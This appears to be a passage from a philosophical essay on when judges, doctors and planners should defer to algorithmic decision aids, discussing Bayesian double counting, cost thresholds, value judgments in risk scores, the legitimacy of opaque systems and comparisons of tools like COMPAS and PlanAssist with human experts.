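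Lange traces the main argument for preemption to Raz and Zagzebski. The argument is that you will be right most often if you adopt the answers of a source that reliably outperforms you, and mixing in your own opinion will only lower your accuracy. Suppose a diagnostic system answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a doctor answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases, they will disagree in 26, and the system will be right in 18 of those. If the doctor always follows the system, she will be right in 90 cases. If she follows her own view in a random half of the disagreements, she will be right in 85.

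But a doctor can choose which disagreements to act on. Suppose that in five of the 26 disagreements she has a relevant fact that the system was not given, and that she is right in four of those five. If she departs from the system only in those five cases, she will be right in 93 out of 100. The track-record argument works against someone who mixes in her own opinion out of habit or pride. It does not show that she should never depart from the system, because a system that does well on average can still do poorly in a few cases that she can recognise.

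This is also the first of three objections that Lange takes from the debate about human authorities and considers more serious for AI. An authority can miss reasons that a non-expert has. He fears that users who have seen an AI system's impressive results will assume that it already took their reasons into account.

His second objection is that preemption can trap people in a corrupt community whose authorities they have learned to trust. Human authorities sometimes reveal that they are unreliable by contradicting themselves or departing from the standards of their field. Lange thinks AI systems lack such signs because they show no hesitation or self-doubt. This seems overstated for risk tools. A calibrated tool conveys uncertainty quite well when it gives a probability of 55%, and testers can look for systematic errors in thousands of outputs. The objection applies better to systems that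 give only a verdict or express every answer with the same confidence.

The third objection is that a doctor who defers to an opaque classifier gives up her medical reasoning and gets only an output in return, whereas someone who defers to a human expert can often reconstruct roughly how the expert reasoned. A defender of preemption could answer that the doctor can remember her reasons as long as she does not count them when she decides. That answer is fair for a single diagnosis but weaker for a career, because a doctor who never uses her own reasoning may lose the ability to notice when the classifier is wrong.

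### Lange's total evidence view

On the total evidence view, an authority's judgment is one reason among others. It may count for far more than the rest, but the decision-maker still weighs it together with her own reasons. Löschke thinks that AI advice requires this view, whatever the right view about human experts, because nothing else secures meaningful human control. That reason is practical, so someone who cared only about accuracy could reject it. Lange offers an epistemic reason for human oversight, which is that someone has to notice when a generally reliable system has gone wrong.

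He turns the view into a rule with four grounds for withholding or reconsidering deference:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence that the system is systematically biased or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account.

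"Otherwise", the rule ends, the user defers.

The first ground applied directly to Eric Loomis, since Wisconsin had not validated COMPAS on its own offenders. Studies that cast doubt on the tool's treatment of black offenders are relevant to the second. The third ground is easy to justify when the two sources' errors are independent, because opposite results from two equally accurate tests leave the doctor knowing no more than she did before. But it can still apply often. Two independent tests that are each right 90% of the time will disagree in 18% of cases, so a hospital that uses both needs a plan for those patients.

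Lange expects few current systems to qualify easily for deference. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing reliability checks, and a way for users to detect that one of the four grounds applies. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems can come close to qualifying if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question odd results.

The last clause of the rule is in some tension with his rejection of preemption. He rejects preemption because it replaces the user's reasons, but he tells users to defer if they find none of the four grounds for withholding deference. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's temperature and pulse point away from sepsis, but Sepsis Watch, which uses both measurements, gives a high risk. If none of the four grounds applies, she should presumably accept the high risk, and her own interpretation of the measurements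 no longer counts. A defender of preemption would tell her the same, and could also accept most of the four grounds, since a source that is biased or not competent on a question is no authority on it.

Lange could reply that "defer" means giving the output great weight, not complete control, and he does describe his account as partial aggregation. But then the rule leaves open how much weight the output should get, which is what a doctor facing a high-risk alarm needs to know. A better reply is to accept some preemption. Whether the doctor's reasons count would then depend on whether the output already reflects them. She should put the output ahead of her own reading of the temperature if the system uses temperature better than she does, but she should add any fact the system never received.

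### The formal condition and a worked example

Philosophers who represent belief by probabilities can write deference as an equation:

P(p | source says x) = x

Here p is a claim, for instance that a defendant will reoffend within two years, and x is the probability that the source assigns to it. The left-hand side is the probability the decision-maker gives to p once she learns the source's figure. If a judge defers to a risk tool, a score of 30% makes her 30% confident that the defendant will reoffend. Good calibration makes this reasonable, because if 30% of the defendants with that score reoffend and she knows nothing else relevant about this one, she has no better figure to use.

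The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to this kind of inference in the 1940s. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. The figure is a reasonable degree of belief for a decision-maker with limited information, and she should revise it when she learns more. Allport was right, though, that it is not a fixed property of the person.

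Suppose the judge learns that the defendant has completed a treatment programme since the assessment, and that completing it is four times likelier among people who do not reoffend than among people who do. The tool had no information about the programme. Assume too that completion is independent of the tool's inputs given the outcome: among people who reoffend, those with good and bad records are equally likely to have completed it, and the same holds among people who don't. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of reoffending by one quarter:

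3/7 × 1/4 = 3/28, which is a probability of 3/31, or about 9.7%

Counting people gives the same result. Of 1,000 defendants with a score of 30%, 300 will reoffend and 700 will not. If 10% of the first group (30 people) and 40% of the second (280 people) completed the programme, then 30 of the 310 people who completed it, or 9.7%, will reoffend. Whether a 9.7% risk is low enough for probation is a value judgement.

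Now suppose that the assessment came after the programme, and that completion was one of the tool's inputs. Then the 30% already takes completion into account. Without that input, and under the same assumption of independence, the score would have been about 63%. A judge who lowers 30% to 9.7% has counted the programme twice and believes the risk to be less than a third of what it is. The score, the defendant, the fact and defence counsel's argument are the same in both cases, so the judge can tell which case she is in only by checking the tool's list of inputs.

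Most real cases fall in between. The tool may have no information about the programme but use employment and earlier convictions, and people with steady jobs and short records may be more likely to finish treatment. The score then already reflects part of what finishing treatment would tell a judge. If, among people with a score of 30%, those who don't reoffend are only one and a half times as likely to have finished treatment as those who do, the risk for someone who finished falls to about 22%. Judges need this ratio for people with the same score, and they will seldom know it. They may know that treatment helps, but not whether the right ratio is 4 or 1.2, and with 1.2 the risk falls only to 26%.

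To be consistent, a judge who lowers the score for defendants with a certificate must also raise it for those without one. In the version where the tool has no information about the programme, 690 of the 1,000 defendants did not complete it, and 270 of those 690 will reoffend, a risk of 39%. If the judge leaves their score at 30%, she will underestimate the danger overall.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the best-known example of when to override a formula. A formula predicts with 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick with the formula, even though it may be excellent and includes nothing about leg injuries.

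The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data behind it, so a decision-maker who adjusts for one is unlikely to count it twice. A broken leg is also easy to confirm, and its effect is large and well understood. Suppose a newly broken leg is 100 times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go out. The odds of 9 to 1 in favour of going to the cinema then become 9 to 100, and the probability falls from 90% to about 8%.

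Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 comparisons found statistical prediction at least as good as clinical judgment in all of them. He thought a clinician should depart from a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, but otherwise very seldom. A judge's impression that a defendant is remorseful is a much weaker reason to depart from a risk score. Many defendants appear remorseful, the appearance is hard to verify, and the judge probably doesn't know how strongly it relates to reoffending among people with the same score.

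A broken-leg case could also arise in the planning example. If neighbours could show that a farm's air scrubber had been out of order for months, AERIUS's emission factor for housing with a working scrubber would be the wrong one, however good the dispersion model was. The province should then correct the input and run the calculation again. Lange similarly suggests prompting a system for an updated assessment. Where the software allows it, this is safer than adjusting the output by hand, because the system then combines the new fact with the others.

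A decision-maker therefore needs to know a source's inputs before she can properly defer to it, whether the source is a human expert or an algorithm. A judge who receives a probation officer's opinion can ask whether the officer knew about the treatment programme. If she receives a checklist score instead, she can read the items. A doctor who knows that a classifier received only the scan can take the patient's family history into account herself.

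Knowing the inputs is less demanding than understanding the whole system. If a vendor published the list of inputs but kept the weights secret, judges could still avoid the worst double counting. The list would not settle every case, because an input may have almost no weight. That is harmless if developers found that it didn't improve predictions beyond the other inputs, but not if the training data recorded it badly. A judge can leave the score alone if testing shows that defendants with a score of 30% reoffend at that rate whether or not they completed the programme.

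### Whether experts should educate a court or receive its deference

In 1993 the American legal scholars Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller asked whether experts should educate a court or whether the court should defer to them. An expert who educates explains enough of her field for the judge or jurors to reach the conclusion by their own reasoning, whereas a court that defers accepts the conclusion on her authority. Allen and Miller favoured education because a trial is supposed to end in a reasoned judgment by the people appointed to decide the case.

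One objection to educating jurors rather than letting them defer is that it takes too long. Allen (1994), in *Expertise and the Daubert Decision*, concedes that jurors might need months of instruction in some cases, but finds it much harder to think of cases that no amount of instruction could make intelligible. He also points out that the law does not let jurors defer to outsiders in non-scientific disputes that take months to explain, and asks why it should be more deferential when the subject is technical.

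In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, Brewer is more pessimistic about what non-experts can do. He imagines that mathematicians disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and that someone proposes to have a dozen people who know no mathematics hear both sides and decide. He argues that American courts use procedures disturbingly close to this one. Judges and jurors who do not understand the aims and methods of science choose between opposing experts by credentials, reputation and demeanour, and Brewer calls their choice epistemically arbitrary.

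He derives from this a norm of "intellectual due process", which requires that the reasoning behind a legal decision not be arbitrary in this sense. A finding that violates the norm can still be correct by chance, as a coin toss can. *No Need to Toss a Coin* treats the norm as part of the rule of law, so that an epistemically arbitrary decision also lacks legal justification.

Brewer is persuasive about demeanour but less so about credentials. If certified specialists are right more often than uncertified ones, a juror has a reason, though a crude one, to prefer the certified specialist. Goldman's other kinds of evidence can supply better reasons. But in a typical trial both experts have respectable credentials and neither has a record that anyone has checked, so the juror may have only their demeanour to judge by.

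Another response, which Cheng proposes in *The Consensus Rule*, is for courts to ask what the relevant expert community believes rather than whether the scientific claim is true. Cheng, Currier and Hampton (2023), in *Embracing Deference*, defend such deference by quoting Judge Learned Hand's remark that experts are necessary precisely because jurors are incompetent to judge such matters. For a decision aid, the court would ask whether researchers who study such tools accept this one for the use in question. Agreement among several tools would not count as a consensus, especially if the tools were built from the same data.

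Whether a court can learn how software reaches its outputs or must decide whether to defer depends on the system. An expert could explain a short checklist to a judge in a few minutes, and specialists could explain AERIUS's formulas with more time. For a large neural network, nobody can give the court the reasons behind a particular output, so the court can only defer or refuse to on that point. But an expert can teach the court what the inputs were, whom the system was validated on and how often it erred. Learning this takes far less than months, and it gives a judge reasons for deferring, which Brewer thinks most jurors lack when they choose between two confident witnesses.

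The notice that the Wisconsin Supreme Court required after Loomis's appeal provides some of this education. Its warnings concern whether to rely on the score at all, but do not identify which facts the score already reflects. If defence counsel mentions a completed treatment programme, the judge still cannot tell whether to adjust the score.

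## Value judgments built into scores and forecasts

A judge who knows exactly which facts a risk score reflects must still decide how much risk is too much. Suppose a tool and an experienced probation officer both put a defendant's chance of reoffending at 30%, and both have excellent records. Those records support the estimate, but not any view about whether a court should accept that risk to keep someone out of prison. Goldman's argument for trusting track records relied on questions whose answers become plain later, such as whether an eclipse occurs. In two years people will know whether the police arrested the defendant again, but nothing that happens by then will show whether a 30% risk was acceptable.

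Human experts often go beyond their expertise by presenting value judgments as if they were technical findings. A traffic engineer who knows better than anyone how long the queues at a junction will be may also call the development unacceptable, as if that followed from the queues. Some people may be wiser than others about values, but there is no agreed way to identify them, and their wisdom would not by itself entitle them to decide for everyone else. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, borrows an example from the political philosopher David Estlund: even if the Pope had direct access to God's will, that would not justify a state in coercing atheists on Catholic grounds.

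### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that experts cannot simply supply the facts and leave the values to decision-makers. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

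Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let someone else act on it. This is good advice for decision aids, since "30%" leaves more of the decision to the judge than "high risk" does. But Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that value judgments also enter earlier, while researchers are producing the evidence. In research on whether dioxins cause cancer, different pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. Classifying borderline slides as malignant makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, while classifying them as benign makes regulators more likely to allow a harmful one. The final probability does not show how the pathologist classified those slides.

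Developers of decision aids make similar choices when they decide whether an ambiguous shadow in a training scan counts as a tumour, or whether an arrest without a conviction counts as reoffending. If such arrests count, the tool will give higher scores to people whom the police arrest often, including some who have done nothing. A calibration test will not reveal this if the testers count the same arrests. Probation officers learn from the same police records, so their judgments may be skewed in the same way.

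### The threshold rule

The relation between errors and action can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability that a defendant will reoffend, C_fp the cost of a false alarm and C_fn the cost of a missed case. If a court flags the defendant as high risk, the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C_fp. If it does not, the expected cost is p × C_fn. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

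p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for flagging a defendant is 50%. If a missed case is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. A defendant with a 30% risk is therefore flagged only under the second assumption, even though the risk estimate is the same under both.

If 1,000 defendants each have a 30% risk, flagging all of them produces 700 false alarms, and flagging none produces 300 missed cases. If both errors are equally bad, flagging no one is better. If a missed case is as bad as four false alarms, the 300 missed cases are equivalent to 1,200 false alarms, and flagging everyone is better.

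The formula also works in reverse. If a tool flags people at a threshold t, its users are acting as if a missed case were (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 10% implies a ratio of nine to one. Any threshold implies a ratio, even if the vendor never considered costs and simply labelled the top fifth of scores "high". The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read as a ratio of costs, his maxim makes a false alarm ten times as bad as a missed case, which gives a threshold for conviction of 10/11, or about 91%.

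A judge can work out the implied ratio only if she knows what probability corresponds to the label. COMPAS reports risk on a 10-point scale, and a judge needs a conversion to know what probability an 8 represents, since it does not mean 80%. The notice that Wisconsin requires does not explain how the threshold trades one error against the other. Binns thinks a bank that scores loan applicants should be ready to defend its error rates and the reasonableness of its thresholds. A court system has at least as much reason to ask a vendor to do the same.

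Probation officers who write "high risk" also apply a threshold, and two officers in the same office may apply different ones. A judge can ask an officer what "high" means, though the officer may never have defined it as a number. Software at least applies the same threshold every time, and the vendor could print it on the report.

### A preference that belongs to the patient

In medicine, the person who should weigh the outcomes is often clearly the patient. Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals, ranked cancer treatments for a given patient. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall objected in 2019 that it ranked them by survival, as if every patient's main aim were to live as long as possible. A violinist might refuse a drug that on average adds a few months of life but can leave the fingers numb. She could accept all of the system's forecasts and still think the ranking was wrong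 for her.

An oncologist can make the same assumption, but the duty of informed consent requires her to describe the alternatives, and the patient can then mention the violin. Haupt counts this duty among the controls on professional advice. An oncologist who sees only a ranked list, however, may not realize that she should ask what matters to the patient. McDougall proposed designing such systems so that the patient's own values shape the ranking. A simpler remedy would be to show survival and side effects separately, with no overall ranking, although some patients do want a recommendation.

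### What planning forecasts fix in advance

A planning decision affects too many people to ask each of them what matters most, so the forecasters' assumptions have more influence. To forecast traffic, a consultant estimates how many trips a development will generate, adds them to expected growth in other traffic, and calculates queues at nearby junctions in a future year. The result depends on which existing sites the consultant treats as comparable, how many residents they expect to cycle, and which hour they model. Critics call this approach "predict and provide". If planners project future car use from past use and build roads to accommodate it, the new roads help make the projection come true.

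Estimates of housing need contain choices of a different kind. Under the standard method that England adopted in December 2024, a council's annual need starts at 0.8% of its existing homes. If local house prices exceed five times local earnings, the method multiplies that figure by

1 + 0.95 × (ratio − 5) / 5

For a council with 100,000 homes and a price-to-earnings ratio of 10, the formula starts with 800 homes a year and raises that to 1,560. If ministers had chosen a multiplier of 0.5 instead of 0.95, the council's need would be 1,200. Statisticians can measure prices and earnings, but no survey could show that 0.95 is the right multiplier. It reflects how much building the government wants in expensive places. The press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times* repeats the government's aim of 1.5 million homes in one Parliament. That aim is legitimate, but a resident who objects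 to the 1,560 needs to challenge the choice of multiplier rather than the arithmetic.

Environmental models limit which effects are counted. AERIUS, the Dutch nitrogen model, has a 25 km cut-off, which may be technically justified but also means that no permit will depend on nitrogen that lands further away. Objectors cannot dispute such assumptions unless they know about them, which was part of the complaint in the Dutch nitrogen case.

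English planning inquiries separate evidence from judgment fairly clearly. The main parties write a statement of the facts they agree on, specialist witnesses face cross-examination on the rest, and an inspector decides how much weight each effect deserves. In a 1995 case about a Tesco store, Lord Hoffmann said that whether a consideration is relevant is a question of law, but its weight is a matter of planning judgment for the planning authority.

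A recent case shows the inspector's freedom has limits. According to Mondaq's *Infrastructure Planning Blog 70*, a developer wanted to build up to 140,000 square metres of business space near a motorway junction at Banbury. The inspector found that it would cause significant but not "severe" extra congestion. National policy at the time allowed refusal on highways grounds only if the effect on safety was unacceptable or the remaining effect on the road network was severe. The inspector nevertheless gave the congestion substantial weight and dismissed the appeal mainly because of it. In *Greystoke CB Ltd* (2026), Mr Justice Coppel held that this was unlawful.

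In that decision, engineers could estimate the queues, the inspector had to judge whether they were severe, and ministers had already decided how much anything less than severe could count. Software that calculates a delay of 90 seconds does the engineer's work. If it also labels the delay "severe" because someone set the limit at 80 seconds, that person has made part of the inspector's judgment, and the parties may mistake the label for a technical finding.

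### Official guidance and planning tools in late 2026

The Planning Inspectorate employs these inspectors. Its *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* requires anyone submitting evidence to declare any deliberate use of AI to draft or substantially rewrite text, summarise or analyse material, or make images. They must state what the AI did and what checks they made, and accept responsibility for the content. Spellchecking does not need to be declared. If several experts contribute to a case, each one who used AI must make a separate declaration.

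Haycock (2026), in *AI In Planning Casework*, describes how the rules on declaring AI use have changed. The first version, from September 2024, asked parties to name the tool and label AI-generated content in the document. The February 2026 version replaced the labels with a short statement, and since 23 September 2026 parties no longer have to name the tool. This makes the declaration easier to write but less useful to an opponent who knows that a particular tool invents quotations. For nationally significant infrastructure projects, the examining authority can reject a submission that does not declare its use of AI. In other cases, improper use may count as unreasonable behaviour and lead to an award of costs. Wales has had separate guidance since June 2026, the Welsh Government's *How to use AI responsibly* (2026). The Scottish Government's *Planning and Environmental Appeals* covers how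 Scotland's appeals body may use AI in its own casework.

The English guidance includes a sample declaration in which a planning agent states that AI played no part in their professional judgment of whether the scheme deserves permission. This is the right line to draw, but the agent in the example has used AI to find the relevant policies and pick out the key topics in residents' comments. If the AI misses a policy on overshadowing, the agent may never form a judgment about overshadowing. The Planning Inspectorate guards against part of this problem by requiring councils that summarise documents with AI to send the originals as well, because a summary may omit something the inspector has to consider. This safeguard works only if someone reads the originals, and Haycock reports a growing number of extremely long AI-written objections and more use of AI to summarise them.

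The government's own tools are mostly for councils. One of them, Extract, turns old planning documents and maps into digital data. England's housing ministry (MHCLG) reports in *Extract is here* (2026) that 34 planning authorities took part in research and testing before the tool opened to all councils. Its errors are factual, and an officer can find them by comparing the data with the old map.

PlanAssist, which Google DeepMind developed with the government, comes closer to a decision. It deals with householder applications, such as loft conversions and extensions. According to OKdiario's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*, the system checks that the documents are complete, looks for constraints such as protected trees, compares the proposal with local and national policy and searches neighbours' objections. It then drafts a report with references, which a planning officer can edit. After trials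 in Barnet, Camden and Dorset, the government announced on 30 October 2026 that 12 more councils would use it on live cases over 12 months. If that goes well, the government wants to offer the tool throughout England by the end of 2027, though councils will not have to use it.

DeepMind's announcement, *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), claims a reduction of up to 58% in the time officers spend assessing these applications. According to OKdiario, the company also reports that officers approved more than 70% of the draft reports unchanged. The approval rate could be high because the drafts were good or because the officers were in a hurry. Councils could find out which by asking officers to assess a sample of applications without seeing the draft.

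PlanAssist's recommendation covers both questions of fact, such as whether a protected tree stands in a garden, and value judgments, such as whether a dormer window would spoil the character of a street. An image published with GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) shows an application form with a green stamp reading "PlanAssist Recommended Approval - for planner review". The stamp makes clear that a planner decides, but a planner who sees it before looking at the drawings starts with someone else's judgment about the street.

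Elected councillors will also have less opportunity to correct that view, because new rules that came into force on 31 October limit their power to call in applications for a committee to decide. The Local Government Association's *Review planning decision rules a year earlier to assess democratic impact* warns that the rules could erode the democratic role of planning committees. The effect on loft conversions is probably small, since officers already decided most of them, but it could be larger if councils later use similar tools for bigger schemes.

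*AI could be the tool*, an opinion essay in the Irish publication The Journal, argues that AI could make planning decisions depend less on individual planners' idiosyncrasies, but concedes that officials would first have to replace much of the vague language in planning documents. That would shift value judgments from planners to whoever writes the precise rules. The public could see and debate those rules before any application arrived. But precise rules would also block some good proposals, as when a four-metre limit on the depth of extensions rules out a good one of 4.2 metres.

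### Sentencing and public condemnation

Sentencing raises a further difficulty, because a sentence is supposed to express a judgment as well as apply one. *Justice by Algorithm*, an article about AI in criminal sentencing, develops this point with two imaginary judges. Judge Judy weighs each case herself. Judge Joe always follows a program called ProTRACTOR, whose recommendations are assumed to be exactly as accurate as Judy's sentences. Anything lost in Joe's court must therefore be something other than accuracy.

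The article's answer builds on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that punishment differs from a parking fine because it expresses a community's condemnation. That condemnation matters to victims because it shows that their community takes their rights seriously. The article argues that sentencing can also express it, even if people are punished for another reason, such as preventing crime. But someone has to do the condemning, and Joe does not do it when he relies on ProTRACTOR for his sentences. If the program had a hidden racial bias, his sentences would be biased even though he was not, because they would not reflect his values. He can answer for using the program, but not for giving one burglar three years and another five.

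Requiring judges to keep meaningful control over each sentence would solve the problem in principle. The article argues that this is unlikely to work in practice, since judges may not understand the program, vendors may keep its workings secret, and people tend to trust recommendations too much. Requiring control by any human, such as the programmer, would be too weak, because a private individual cannot condemn on everyone's behalf. The article therefore proposes a principle of "meaningful public control", under which the people in control must have standing to act for the political community. They could be judges or members of a public agency that designs the algorithm. A private company could also design it, but only under specifications strict enough to keep the company's own preferences out. Machine learning makes such control harder because no programmer writes the rule that produces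 a given recommendation.

Suppose Joe got rid of ProTRACTOR and always copied the recommendation in the probation officer's presentence report. His sentences would still not express his own judgment. But the officer works for the public and can explain why this burglary deserved more punishment than the last one, so the sentence could still count as the community's condemnation. This principle therefore gives a reason, other than the officer being human, to treat the officer differently from a private vendor's program. Copying a recommendation from a private consultant the defence had hired would violate the principle too.

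It also permits a judge to read out sentences set by a well-explained state algorithm, which many people will find odd. Mandatory sentences make this less strange. A judge who has to impose a fixed minimum has no control over it, yet few people doubt that the legislature is condemning the crime. But the legislature condemns a type of crime without having looked at the defendant, and an algorithm's designers would be doing the same.

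The argument is weaker against COMPAS as Wisconsin permits it, because COMPAS estimates risk and does not recommend a sentence. The article quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that punishment is a way of telling offenders "this is how wrong what you did was". Adding months for a high risk of reoffending distorts that message, because the extra time concerns what the person may do later, and the distortion is just as great when a probation officer estimates the risk. Retributivists, who think that a sentence should be proportionate to the crime, have the same reason to reject the extra time in both cases, and would not let the threshold rule set the length of a sentence whatever the costs. Wisconsin's ban on using the score to lengthen a sentence respects this concern, but there is no obvious reason to apply the ban only to software.

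### Legitimacy and public scrutiny

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, extends the worry from sentencing to public decisions in general. By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He separates the privacy concern that governments collect and use data secretly from the concern about opacity. He thinks opacity threatens legitimacy, which coercive public decisions need in order to have rightful authority over people.

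Danaher holds that legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. A court could not justify cruelty to witnesses by pointing to more accurate verdicts, and a respectful procedure that reliably led to disaster would not be legitimate either. He models his argument on Estlund's discussion of rule by the knowledgeable. If some outcomes really are better, and some people are better at identifying them, it seems to follow that those people should decide. Governments are tempted to rely on algorithms that get better results for the same reason. But people subject to an opaque system cannot understand its decisions or take a meaningful part in them, so the procedure loses legitimacy even as the results improve. Keeping an official in the process may not help, because one who cannot interpret the system is badly placed to overrule it. Danaher sees no satisfactory way to resist or accommodate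 the growing reliance on such systems.

The philosopher Bartek Chomanski replies that incomprehensibility is a reason to doubt a decision's legitimacy, but that an incomprehensible decision can still be legitimate. He grants that an algorithm people can understand only after expensive training is not much more open than a public consultation held in a place accessible only by helicopter. But he then imagines a Queen Oona, who judges criminal cases with the usual human faults and is advised by a sage who never explains herself. Independent auditors find that the advice makes Oona's verdicts more accurate, and later that the sage alone would do better still, so Oona defers whenever the two disagree. Chomanski thinks we should accept this, because we would welcome the same improvement if it came from Oona's own experience, even if she could not put what she had learned into words.

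He adds that real judges are less transparent than they appear. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Sporer reviewed research in 2010 and found that judges' stated reasons were an unreliable guide to what had influenced their sentences. In one study of bail, judges cited many factors, but the prosecutor's recommendation predicted their decisions. This is a serious problem for anyone who compares opaque software with an ideal judge. Stated reasons still have some value, because a defendant can appeal against a bad reason even if it didn't influence the judge.

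Chomanski's story works because Oona is asking whether the defendant committed the crime, a question with a right answer that auditors can in principle compare verdicts with. If the sage told Oona how many years a burglary deserves, or how many false alarms are worth one prevented assault, someone would have to choose a standard before auditors could check the advice. Chomanski's reply therefore supports deference to opaque forecasts much better than deference to opaque recommendations.

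Ferreira argues in *Inscrutable processes* that people can properly follow guidance they cannot assess, as patients do with doctors, because societies divide up the work of deliberation. A child who stays away from a hot stove because a parent said so avoids a burn as surely as one who understands heat. This argument has a similar limit, because it assumes that the aim is worthwhile, and nobody disputes that a child should avoid burns. Ferreira also holds that developers and their clients remain answerable for the data a system learns from and the criteria it pursues.

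Good results alone do not show who was entitled to choose a decision aid's aim. *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* criticizes writers on automated decisions for often confusing legitimacy with accuracy, expertise or public acceptance. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues against Danaher that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. On that view, a secret threshold is objectionable because it prevents defendants from disputing a choice that affects their liberty, but an opaque method of reading old maps may be unobjectionable.

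Binns asks whose standards should prevail when a decision-maker justifies a system and the affected person rejects the justification. Always deferring to the decision-maker would make accountability a formality, while always deferring to the affected person would let anyone veto even the most carefully designed system. He draws on public reason, the idea that rules must rest on principles that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. A bank or a court would then have to justify its system, including the values in it, by such principles.

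Public reason can rule out some choices. For example, no court could defend giving missed cases more weight when the defendant is black. But public reason does not settle whether the ratio should be four to one or three to one, because reasonable people can accept either.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk wants governments to justify a whole system by standards that a political process has set, in terms the public can understand. The justification would include how the system distributes benefits and burdens. She prefers this to telling individuals what they would have to change to get another result. Parents flagged by a child-protection algorithm might learn that they should move house or stop drinking, and with so much at stake they would have to comply without knowing whether the advice made sense. She is also sceptical of full technical disclosure, which she thinks gives power to the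 experts who can read it.

For a risk tool, a legislature could set the cost ratio after a public debate, and the courts could publish each year how many defendants in each group the tool wrongly flagged and how many reoffenders it missed. Few parole boards have ever published as much about their own decisions. Voters might still choose badly, because most of them will never be sentenced and can demand fewer missed cases while a small number of defendants are harmed by the false alarms. A public vote on the ratio would therefore need limits of the kind Binns describes and a court willing to enforce them.

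## Testing a decision aid's record against human experts'

Once a court system has decided how to weigh missed cases against false alarms, it can count both kinds of error for a risk tool and for the probation officers who assess the same defendants. Few court systems count the officers' errors. Institutions mostly judge human experts by their credentials and standing among peers, and require test results only for software. Equal treatment could therefore mean requiring less proof for software or more for human experts.

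### Credentials and test results

A hospital relies on a qualified radiologist's licence and her colleagues' opinion of her, and may not know what share of her reports were right. Two radiologists with the same certificate can miss very different numbers of tumours, and the certificate stays the same if one of them gets worse.

People can take the same tests as software if a question comes up often and the answer later becomes known. Radiologists and other staff who read mammograms for Britain's screening programme regularly take a test called PERFORMS, which uses scans with known outcomes. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm*, gave the same test to a commercial AI system. On average, the 552 human readers flagged 90% of the cancers (sensitivity) and cleared 76% of the healthy breasts (specificity). At its developer's recommended threshold,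 the system flagged 84% of the cancers and cleared 89% of the healthy breasts. When the researchers adjusted the threshold to match the human readers, it flagged 91% and cleared 77%.

This is about as close as anyone has come to assessing decision aids and human experts in the same way. Such a test is much harder to arrange for a planning inspector, who decides a few varied cases a year, because most of those decisions can't later be checked against a known answer.

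### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before machine learning. After Meehl's 1954 review, the main summary was *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove et al., 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of predictions in medicine and psychology. In a clinical prediction, a person combines the information in their head, whereas a mechanical prediction comes from a formula or table. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a little under half of the studies, about equally good in roughly another half, and clearly worse in only eight. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview material.

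The formulas succeed partly because they always give the same answer to the same facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far judges fall short of this, using 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Across similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Two magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. Short decision trees, made up of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and earlier warrants, could reproduce most of each magistrate's decisions, but the trees differed from one magistrate to another.

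These figures measure consistency, and a magistrate could be consistently wrong. But if two magistrates treat the same young defendants in opposite ways, at least one of them is not using the best rule. A county that demanded a validation study from a vendor but never examined its magistrates' decisions this way would be applying a double standard.

### COMPAS against people without training

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS, the risk tool used in Eric Loomis's case, with people recruited online. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, giving their age, sex, charge and criminal record, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Individuals were right 62% of the time on average. The majority vote of 20 people judging the same defendant was right 67% of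 the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time on the same defendants. A formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) replied in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They reproduced the original result, but pointed out that the participants had learned after every answer whether it was right, feedback that judges don't get. Without it, people did worse, especially at predicting violent crime, which is rare but which they expected far too often. The algorithms also did better than people when both had fuller information, like that in a presentence report.

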